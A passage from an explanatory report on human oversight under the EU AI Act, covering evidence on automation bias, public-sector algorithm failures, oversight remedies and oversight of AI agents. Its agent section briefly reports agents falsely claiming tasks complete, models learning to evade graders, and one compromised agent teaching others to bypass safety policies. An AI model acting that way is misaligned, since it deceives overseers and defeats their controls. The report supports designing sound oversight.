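The legislators justified self-assessment in the Act's recitals as a starting point. Product certifiers mainly have experience with product safety, and Annex III systems pose different risks, so the legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". An expert on surgical robots may know little about discrimination in hiring. Software also changes often, and a queue at the notified body could delay a correction that protects applicants. Outside assessment also involves a conflict of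 interest, because the provider normally chooses and pays the notified body.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* raises a more basic objection to both routes. It argues that Article 14 requires a capability, while a regulator can observe only procedure, such as whether the hospital appointed and trained someone. If so, a notified body could not verify oversight any better than the provider's customers could. The objection holds for an assessment that consists of reading documents, but not for a test with deliberate errors, which measures the capability directly, though imperfectly.

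For human oversight, the kind of evidence matters more than who signs the declaration. A notified body that only reads the manual and presses the stop button would learn less than the CV company learned from its 20 recruiters. Outside review would still add an assessor with no stake in the result, which the company cannot supply itself, and it would be most valuable if that assessor could also require a test with users. The Commission could recommend such tests in its promised guidelines on the high-risk requirements, without sending every CV tool to a notified body.

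For most Annex III systems, the only official outside check will come after sale, from the market surveillance authorities. The Act requires each member state to give them enough permanent staff with expertise in AI, data protection and fundamental rights.

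## Do human overseers catch the errors they are there to catch?

An authority needs some idea of what human reviewers can achieve before it can say that a hospital's recruiters oversee a CV tool badly. Experiments do not supply a single benchmark. In some, reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, while in others even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong. Reviewers also overturn correct outputs, a mistake that Article 14 does not mention.

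### When does a reviewer reduce errors?

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong outputs, or 30, and wrongly overturns 10% of the 950 right ones, or 95. There are now 115 errors, 20 that the reviewer missed and 95 that the reviewer introduced, compared with 50 without the reviewer.

Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer overturns. The share of errors after the review is:

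p(1 − h) + f(1 − p)

Review reduces errors only if this is smaller than p, which simplifies to:

hp > f(1 − p)

The left side is the share of all outputs that the reviewer fixes, and the right side is the share that the reviewer spoils. The more accurate the system, the more careful the reviewer has to be with right outputs:

| Outputs that are wrong | Right outputs that a reviewer who corrects 60% of errors can overturn before doing net harm |
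|---|---|
| 20% | 15% |
| 5% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.6% |

In the invented test of the nurse-ranking tool, for example, the 20 recruiters reopened 86% of the wrong rejections and 7% of the correct ones. One rejection in six was wrong, so they removed far more errors than they created. If fewer than about 7.5% of the tool's rejections were wrong in real use, recruiters who reopened rejections at the same rates would create more errors than they removed.

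That calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. If c₁ is the cost of leaving a wrong output in place and c₂ the cost of overturning a right one, review is worthwhile when:

hpc₁ > f(1 − p)c₂

In the first example the reviewer fixes 30 outputs and spoils 95, so review does more good than harm only if a missed error is more than 3.2 times as harmful as a wrong override. That is quite plausible for the CV tool, since reopening a correct rejection may lead to an unnecessary interview, while missing a wrong one can deprive a nurse of a job. For an insulin dose, overriding a correct recommendation could be as dangerous as accepting a wrong one. The formula also leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time.

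A test that counts only the errors caught can therefore make harmful oversight look good. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, recommends measuring both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. Gaube and colleagues apply the same idea in their definition of effective oversight, which must reduce both the risks from the AI and the risks that human intervention introduces.

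*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people pick out a signal from noise, to analyse the problem. The theory distinguishes between a person's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones and their general readiness to object. A recruiter who merely becomes more suspicious will catch more wrong rejections but also reopen more correct ones. Whether that helps depends on p and the two costs.

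### How often do professionals follow wrong advice?

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with and without help from a language model, and the help raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's answer came with a supporting citation, physicians were more likely to adopt correct advice (77% compared with 34%), but they resisted wrong advice in only 35% of cases, compared with 92% without one. Like many of the explanations in earlier experiments, the citations made people more willing to agree with the AI whether or not it was right.

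Court staff may face a similar task when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit and the court has to decide whether to rule for the plaintiff. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps people check whether such a case meets the legal requirements. Users caught most of the tool's wrong recommendations but accepted some. They gained more accuracy from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones, and for most requirements, people using the tool did at least as well as the tool alone.

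A randomised trial in lung pathology also found little harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and in 12 of those the pathologist adopted its error and was less accurate as a result. Those 12 are a tenth of the diagnoses in which the AI was wrong but only 0.2% of the total, largely because the AI made few mistakes.

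*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found that about 7% of the time, AI advice led people into errors they would probably not have made alone.

Researchers who plant wrong advice have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes the best-known study, published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

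| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done without advice. In a real hospital, users would also quickly stop trusting a product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

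*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a 2023 pilot study on lung cancer in chest X-rays, compared radiologists' readings with and without AI. Radiologists reading alone missed 2.7% of the abnormalities. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on the experimental condition. When the AI wrongly reported an abnormality, false alarms rose from 51.4% without AI to at least 80.5%.

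Experience seems to protect people somewhat against AI errors. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) found that wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), the AI wrongly marked aneurysms on healthy brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable in both cases. The study had only nine readers across three levels of experience, so one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could have accounted for much of the difference.

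Sometimes the overseer does not know the answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people the two answers that an AI rated most likely. They adopted the AI's suggestion in 77% of cases when it was right and in 61% when it was wrong. Lack of knowledge, and not only over-reliance, probably explains the second figure, because people working alone were right on only 19.3% of the questions the AI got wrong. Most of those who rejected a wrong suggestion replaced it with another wrong answer. They noticed the error but did not raise h in the formula, which counts only errors that the reviewer corrects.

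People can still notice things that software misses. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports on three physics experiments run by one person and a team of AI agents. The person detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the specialised agents introduced, partly because other agents found many of them. But in one case the person saw that the measurements were drifting towards one type of structure in the material, which led the agents to discover a bias in how they chose what to measure. The drift was a pattern across many results, much like a CV tool's treatment of foreign diplomas.

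### Do recruiters and bankers correct a discriminatory AI?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment closest to the CV tool. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

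The applicants were real people. The researchers had earlier asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and to decide how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had solved many sums or repaid a lot.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" AI that took both into account and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants with an AI which kind it was, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

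Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Those who decided without AI somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias, because people could still override it to choose the applicants they preferred.

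The professionals often went against the AI's recommendations. Even when it rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. They lost much of the AI's accuracy this way, but still followed it often enough to pass on its discrimination.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They asked for better guidance on when to override the AI and pointed out that nobody tells them how their decisions turn out, so they can't learn which overrides were mistakes.

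Overseers in the experiment had less information than many real recruiters do. They saw only six facts about each applicant, all of which the generic AI also had, and could not open a CV or phone a referee. A hospital recruiter reading a CV might find a nursing licence that the tool had overlooked. But the participants knew in advance that the generic AI might discriminate, while a real recruiter may have to discover this. The study is therefore fairly strong evidence against relying on awareness of possible discrimination alone, but weaker evidence about recruiters who have time to investigate.

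HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment with a similar result. Participants picked three of five candidates for interview, with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, and their choices tended to reflect the bias in the advice. The bias fell by 13% when they first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious preferences. That gain is modest, but an employer could easily introduce the test.

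### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the paper expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations.

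On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27), which is what most overseers under Article 14 do. Neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

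| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This complicates human oversight, since organisations often buy a system because it does the job better than their staff. AI has also improved greatly since 2023, so it now outperforms people at more tasks.

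The meta-analysis does not show that Article 14 is a mistake, though, because the article aims to reduce harm, and average accuracy is a poor measure of harm. An overseer who catches three discriminatory rejections but makes four harmless mistakes lowers the accuracy score but may still protect applicants. The results also varied enormously between experiments, and the differences that the researchers examined explain only part of that variation.

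Later medical trials summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026) fit the same pattern. Doctors who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than doctors who did not, but they did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

### What did officials do with real algorithms?

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. Records from public authorities are messier, but they show how overseers handle real cases when their managers are watching.

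The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, collected several such cases in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One concerns VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate how much danger victims of domestic violence are in. According to an external audit, officers accepted its recommendations 95% of the time.

This figure alone does not prove that the officers were careless, because the system may have been right that often. To find out whether they were, an auditor has to know which recommendations were wrong.

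The Polish case is clearer, because the EDPS describes the obstacles to overrides. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to disagree. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

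In Australia, the Robodebt scheme compared people's tax records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. Investigations found that many processed them without a proper review, partly because management set targets for the number of notices and cared less about whether they were correct. The scheme failed without using sophisticated AI, and giving staff a better interface would not have changed the targets.

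In some cases officials override algorithms often, and this can also do harm. Green's (2021) legal and empirical survey, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently rejected a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, so overrides that were supposed to correct the algorithm's unfairness introduced some unfairness of their own.

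The effect of a tool can also fade. Kentucky judges changed their decisions after the state introduced a risk assessment tool, then drifted back towards their old habits, according to 2018 research by Megan Stevenson described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). An assessment of oversight in the first months after launch may therefore be out of date a year later.

Field evidence on whether human overseers catch errors is mixed, though the failures outnumber the successes. A 2020 study that Green cites found that police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. But a study of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania decide which reports to investigate, found that staff overrode many of its erroneous scores.

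### Do oversight rules make flawed systems acceptable?

Green draws a harsher conclusion from this record. He examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, including the Commission's draft of the AI Act. He argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. Because the policies assume they can, he says, a promise of oversight reassures the public and lets agencies adopt algorithms they should have repaired or rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official who failed to step in.

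Green illustrates this with *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion and did not let the score determine the sentence. Green points out that if a judge may use the score only to support a sentence they would have given anyway, the tool is useless. If the tool is supposed to improve sentences, it has to influence them, and defendants then depend on the judge's ability to recognise a bad score.

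He also objects to measuring oversight by the number of overrides. An algorithm that needs constant correction should be improved or abandoned, no matter how skilled the people correcting it are.

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification.

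The final AI Act addresses part of this criticism, because a provider cannot use oversight to make up for failing the other requirements. But the Act does not require public approval, and it does not expressly require tests with real users. A provider that calls a known fault "acceptable" because recruiters will catch it, without having tested whether they do, is doing what Green warned about.

His first step is also somewhat too strong in light of newer results. The reviewers of default judgments caught most errors, and the pathologists rarely adopted the AI's mistakes. Oversight doesn't fail everywhere, but it is unreliable, which is a good reason to demand evidence that it works in each case.

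#### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept much of the criticism but ask what would have to be true for oversight to work. They argue that an overseer is effective at reducing risk if, and only if, that person meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can actually change the system's behaviour or its effects.
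- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** they are able to pay attention, decide freely and carry out their decision.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk.

These conditions help explain the public-sector failures. The Polish advisers whose managers prohibited changes lacked causal power. The Robodebt staff had the power to stop a notice, but had the wrong intentions because of their targets. Even a conscientious person who watches a fleet of self-driving cars all day while nothing happens will eventually lose concentration, and so lacks self-control in this sense.

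The AI Act covers the first three conditions to some degree, through the controls in Article 14, the information in Article 13 and the deployer's duty to provide training, authority and support. It does not explicitly address intentions. That gap matters because the professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre put their employer's interests first.

The conditions are useful for diagnosing a failure, but not for predicting how many errors an overseer will catch. A motivated recruiter with full authority and a good screen might still overturn 10% of the correct rejections. Sterz and colleagues could reply that this recruiter fails the second condition because they don't know enough. That may be right, but an employer would find out only by testing the recruiter, as Green demands.

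#### Designing for distrust

The legal scholar Johann Laux proposed in 2023 that institutions should assume that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated, and build in safeguards against both. He borrowed the idea from democratic theory, where elections and courts protect citizens without requiring them to trust politicians. The EDPS sets out his six principles. This is how they might apply at the hospital:

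| Principle | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Justification | The hospital explains in a report why it needs the CV tool and what it expects from it |
| Periodic mandates | The outside auditor changes every few years |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide disputed cases |
| Limited institutional competence | The department that bought the tool does not handle complaints about it |
| Justiciability and accountability | A rejected nurse can challenge the decision in court |
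| Transparency | The hospital publishes how its oversight works and how well it performed in tests |

This approach partly overlaps with Green's, as both call for justification and published tests. It keeps the individual overseer but no longer relies on that person alone. However, its principles are largely untested. For example, changing auditors makes it harder for a company to win one over, but each new auditor has to learn how the system works.

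#### Reasons other than accuracy

People may want a human involved in a decision even if that person does not reduce errors. A nurse might reasonably feel that an employer owes her another person's attention before rejecting her, and that someone should be answerable for the decision. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, connects human oversight with non-discrimination, accountability and empathy.

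These are good reasons, and the error formula does not capture them. They could justify a small loss of accuracy, particularly when a decision depends on someone's personal circumstances. But they do not justify an overseer in name only, such as a recruiter who spends eight seconds on the nurse's application before rejecting it.

Accountability also depends on whether the overseer had a real choice. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less about the situation and had less to do with causing the crash. Overseers whose employer gives them no real alternatives may therefore neither prevent harm nor feel responsible for it.

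### Which remedies have researchers tested?

**Making a judgement before seeing the AI's** is a popular suggestion. A recruiter, for example, would read an application and decide on it before seeing the score. The EDPS recommends this for tasks that are not urgent, because it makes automation bias easier to detect. It is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people to make them think. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but people liked it less than easier interfaces.

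In a 2026 randomised trial, Everett and colleagues gave some doctors the AI's opinion first and others the AI's opinion after they had formed their own. *AI Consilium* reports that both groups made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but neither arrangement was automatically better than the AI alone. So having people judge first may matter less than its supporters hope. It also takes time, and a recruiter who assesses every application independently saves none by using the tool.

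Airport security has long used **planted errors**. Threat Image Projection software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. It immediately tells screeners whether they spotted the weapon, which keeps them alert, and it gives their employer a record of how many they miss. The EDPS recommends the technique for overseers of automated decisions but does not report how much it improves detection.

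AESIA would allow deliberate errors only in test environments, but airport screening suggests a way to use them safely in live work. A hospital could add a fictional nurse with a valid licence and a wrongly low score to the recruiter's list. This would show how recruiters perform in their normal work without affecting any real applicant. The hospital should also add fictional applicants who were correctly rejected, to measure how often recruiters overturn correct rejections.

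The evidence that **more time** helps overseers catch errors is thin. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though it brought people's answers closer to the AI's wrong ones when the bias did occur. The experiment produced few cases of automation bias, so it could easily have missed an effect on frequency. It also compared only short periods of work, so it provides little evidence about a recruiter who has already reviewed hundreds of applications that day.

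The effort of making a correction may matter as much as the time available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. If a recruiter can approve a rejection with one click but has to write a paragraph to reopen it, the provider has built a bias towards rejection into the interface. A provider could avoid this by requiring a short reason for both choices or for neither.

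**A second reviewer** can make things better or worse, depending on how the two decisions are combined. Take the reviewer from the start of this section, who corrects 60% of the errors and overturns 10% of the right outputs, and add a second one who is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes:

| Rule | Errors remaining among 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|
| No reviewer | 50 |
| One reviewer | 115 |
| Two reviewers, either can overturn an output | 188.5 |
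| Two reviewers, both must agree to overturn it | 41.5 |

If either reviewer can overturn an output, together they catch 84% of the errors but wrongly overturn 19% of the right outputs. Requiring both to agree lowers these figures to 36% and 1%, and the total number of wrong outputs falls below 50. Letting either reviewer act may still be better where a missed error is much more serious than a wrong override. As with biometric matches, real reviewers' mistakes overlap, so the actual differences would be smaller.

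Evidence conflicts on whether **training** reduces automation bias. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced system failures during training showed less of it. Green cites a 2010 review that found the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. Letting people experience a failure may work better than warning them about one, but a direct comparison would be needed to test this.

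*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent evidence that doctors may benefit more from language models when they are also trained in AI literacy. Simply trying to change people's attitudes looks less useful. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a small 2023 pilot study, researchers gave radiologists different messages about AI before they read mammograms and found no significant difference in their errors.

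**Dividing the work** avoids asking a person to judge a finished answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, some participants answered smaller questions without seeing the AI's answers, and did not show the same over-reliance. But on the questions the AI got wrong, they were not noticeably more accurate than people working without help (20.5% correct, compared with 19.3%). Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The average result was positive but could easily have been due to chance.

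In a related method, the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set contains a single answer, the system acts alone, and if there are several, a person chooses among them. Sterz and colleagues report that for certain tasks, people chose more accurately when they could pick only from this set.

Under Article 14, a provider could use this method to direct a recruiter's attention to the difficult applications, but would have to let the recruiter reject every answer in the set. The recruiter would also need a way to reopen the cases that the system decided alone, since the system can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

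## Do the requirements fit AI agents and general-purpose models?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by planning its own steps and carrying them out with tools such as email, calendars and databases. Suppose the hospital replaces its CV tool with a recruitment agent. The agent reads each nurse's application, asks for missing documents, ranks the applicants, books interviews and sends the rejections. The recruiter used to check one score per applicant, but the agent may take twenty actions per applicant, and it will have finished most of them before anyone could check them.

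### When does an agent become high-risk?

The AI Act does not define agents. *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the Act's definition of an AI system might not cover what agents do autonomously. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions are sufficient, although the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". The Commission has the better argument, because the definition covers systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", and an agent does that whenever it sends an email or changes a database.

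An agent's use determines whether it is high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into nine categories and notes that most share the same basic design, a language model that can operate other software. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes is subject only to Article 50.

In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission treats linked agents as one system if they together serve a high-risk purpose. A component that would be exempt on its own then loses its exemption. If one agent extracts qualifications from CVs and another ranks the applicants, both belong to the high-risk system. An agent that only books rooms for the interviews could stay outside it, because the draft excludes functions that are genuinely separable and do not influence the individual decision.

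BSA, a software industry association, objects in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that a company could become responsible for a high-risk tool that someone else builds with its harmless component. The guidelines' passage on linked agents classifies the combined system, but it does not make every component supplier the provider of that system. The Commission could remove the worry by adding a sentence to make this clear.

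General-purpose assistants raise a harder problem, because the draft guidelines count high-risk uses as part of an assistant's intended purpose unless the provider consistently excludes those uses. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. Many providers would struggle to rebut that presumption because they advertise their assistants for personnel work, legal research and decisions in public authorities.

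The European Commission wants clear and consistent limits across the provider's materials. BSA overstates this when it argues that the draft replaces a test of purpose with a test of capability, and that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use. But BSA has a point about one sentence, which applies the rule in particular where high-risk uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable". The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its foreseeable misuse, and the draft itself places misuse outside the intended purpose. Deleting the sentence, as BSA proposes, would not exempt a company that advertises its assistant for recruitment, because sales materials help define the intended purpose.

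Nannini and colleagues see two safe options for a company that sells a platform for building agents. It can exclude uses such as recruitment and credit through contract terms and technical restrictions, or it can design the platform for the strictest rules that might foreseeably apply. The second option would be expensive, since a method that works well for stopping a recruitment agent may work badly for one that manages a water supply.

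### Who is the provider when one company builds on another's model?

Articles 13 and 14 apply to AI systems, so a company that only supplies the underlying model does not have these duties. It has separate duties, such as giving technical documentation to the companies that build on the model and publishing a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, test it against attacks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when it decides whether to classify the model as posing systemic risk.

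The hospital's recruitment agent could reach it in several ways:

| Situation | Provider of the high-risk system |
|---|---|
| A software firm builds the agent on another company's model and sells it | The software firm |
| The model company builds and sells the agent itself | The model company, which has both sets of duties |
| The hospital makes a general assistant rank nurses, although the assistant's provider clearly excludes recruitment | Probably the hospital, because it has changed the intended purpose |
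| The hospital does the same with an assistant sold for any office task, without exclusions | The assistant's provider, if the draft guidelines are right |

The last case is the most contested. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, and Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to someone who changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk before. If the assistant was already high-risk because of its marketing, the hospital has changed nothing and remains a deployer. DLA Piper starts from the view that the user defines the intended purpose by choosing the specific use, which could make the hospital the provider. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which will need to resolve this.

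A software firm that adapts a model does not usually become the model's provider. Nannini and colleagues cite Commission guidelines under which it does so only if adapting the model takes more than a third of the compute originally used to train it. The firm is still the provider of its agent, and must design the agent so that people can oversee it, even if the firm cannot see inside the model.

### What agents change for the overseer

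An agent is harder to monitor because it takes so many steps. If three hundred nurses apply and the agent takes twenty steps for each, a recruiter who spent thirty seconds on every step would need fifty hours. Even if each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are unrelated, about 18% of the applications will contain at least one error. A recruiter who spot-checks single steps would rarely see an error, so the screen should show all the steps for one applicant together.

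*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a reviewer complies with the wording of Article 14 but defeats its purpose. It may not comply even with the wording, because oversight has to be effective and reviewers don't read properly when they get thousands of requests. The paper does regard approving a proposed action and logging the decision as the kind of oversight the Act envisages. If the recruitment agent asked for approval only before a rejection, reviewing 250 rejections at three minutes each would take 12.5 hours. Fewer requests would also reduce automation bias, since people who see a confirmation box all day learn to click through it without reading.

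Relying only on an agent's own report to interpret its output is risky. Nannini and colleagues describe tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported a task as complete when the underlying system showed that it was not. A recruiter who uses an agent therefore needs records from the email server and the personnel database as well as the agent's summary.

The power to override an agent matters most before it does something irreversible, such as sending an email, paying money or changing a live database. Nannini and colleagues conclude that reviewing such actions afterwards is insufficient if the risk from being unable to undo them is unacceptable. The provider must then add approval requests or other ways to intervene in real time, and should let the deployer adjust which actions the agent may take alone. Where the remaining risk is acceptable, they see no need for prior approval.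 Their reading is sound on approval, but the overseer must still be able to reject an individual output.

The provider also has to enforce these limits outside the language model. An agent that summarises someone's inbox needs permission to read emails, but not to send or delete them. An instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a safeguard, because the model may not follow it. Nannini and colleagues add that a model may have learned to evade oversight if its training rewarded it for getting past human or automated graders. The recruitment agent should therefore have no access to the function that sends rejections. A separate program could send them once the recruiter has approved them.

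When several agents work at once, a correction has to reach all of them. If the recruiter corrects the ranking after a scheduling agent has copied it, the scheduling agent will go on inviting the wrong people unless the software also updates that copy. Faults can also spread between agents. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, one compromised agent taught others to bypass safety policies. The draft international guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, will help little here because, according to Nannini and colleagues, it assumes a single system that presents separate outputs to a reviewer.

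Stopping an agent mid-task can leave the work half done. When the recruiter presses the stop button, the agent may already have rejected forty nurses, invited ten and changed the records of twenty-five. Reaching a safe state would mean cancelling the queued emails, completing or undoing any half-finished record, and listing what the agent has already done.

Nannini and colleagues propose a more selective pause when a single action needs human approval. The software traces which later steps depend on that action and suspends only those, so one doubtful diploma, for example, would not block three hundred applications. Before the suspended steps resume, the software checks them again against current information.

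However, the cases are not fully independent, because applicants compete for the same posts. If the agent fills the last interview slot while one nurse's application is on hold, the recruiter's decision in her favour comes too late. The provider would have to treat the slot as a shared dependency and reserve it. The overseer needs a full stop as well as a selective pause, because they may have lost confidence in the agent itself.

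### Setting limits in advance

Baum and colleagues propose "anticipatory oversight" for agents, in which people decide beforehand what the agent may do and when it must ask. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings, each time for a good reason, such as short notice or a scheduling conflict. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are her students. She would have objected to this pattern, but she could not have seen it from any single refusal.

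Approving every reply would defeat the point of having the agent, and a review at the end of the week would come after the students had lost their meetings. Baum and colleagues want her to set out her priorities in a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It has four kinds of content, which the hospital might fill in like this:

| Content | Possible entry for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
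| Purposes | Fill twelve nursing posts; overlooking a qualified nurse is worse than a slow reply |
| Limits on authority | May read applications and propose interviews; may not send rejections or contact current employers |
| Considerations to weigh | A career break is not a weakness; a licence from another EU country may be valid |
| Conditions for asking a person | An unreadable diploma, or a high share of foreign diplomas among the proposed rejections |

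People then inspect what the agent did and revise the agenda for the next round. Baum and colleagues don't expect anyone to think of everything at the start. They also accept that an agenda is only a statement of intent unless something makes the agent follow it, which could be the model's training, restrictions built into its decision process, or outside barriers such as the separate program that sends rejections.

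The arrangement can fail in four ways: the people in charge leave something important out of the agenda, the software doesn't turn the agenda into a form the agent can use, the agent doesn't comply, or nobody inspects the results. The provider is responsible for the second and third failures. The deployer is responsible for the first and usually the fourth, unless the system produces records that nobody could interpret.

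Baum and colleagues make a philosophical argument for the proposal and do not test it in an experiment. Its weak point is that an agent asks for help only under conditions someone foresaw. If the agent misreads a legible licence, the case may meet none of the conditions in the table. The hospital would still need to check a random sample of the cases the agent treated as routine.

#### Is that oversight "in use"?

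Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee a system effectively "during the period in which they are in use". That period can reasonably mean the years for which the hospital may use its agent, not just the seconds in which the agent acts. On this reading, a recruiter who sets limits on Monday for a new vacancy and tightens them on Thursday is overseeing a system in use, even though the limits are set before the agent acts. Baum and colleagues similarly count task-setting, action and inspection as parts of an agent's operation.

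This argument does not work for limits that the provider fixes before sale and nobody at the hospital can change. Such limits may be valuable safety features, but they are part of the system's design. Nannini and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that the article requires effective oversight during use as well as an architecture that provides for it.

Even limits that the hospital sets itself are not enough on their own to satisfy Article 14. An overseer must be able to disregard or override the output in a particular case and to stop the system safely, and a list of rules does not provide either ability. Advance limits probably satisfy Article 14 if the agent also pauses before taking irreversible actions, hands over doubtful cases to someone with time to deal with them, and has a working stop function. Baum and colleagues likewise present advance limits as a complement to live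 intervention.

They think companies should postpone using a high-risk agent if current technology cannot meet the conditions for anticipatory oversight. They leave open whether using the agent anyway would breach Article 14, because that depends on its risks, autonomy and context.

### Can anyone interpret what an agent does?

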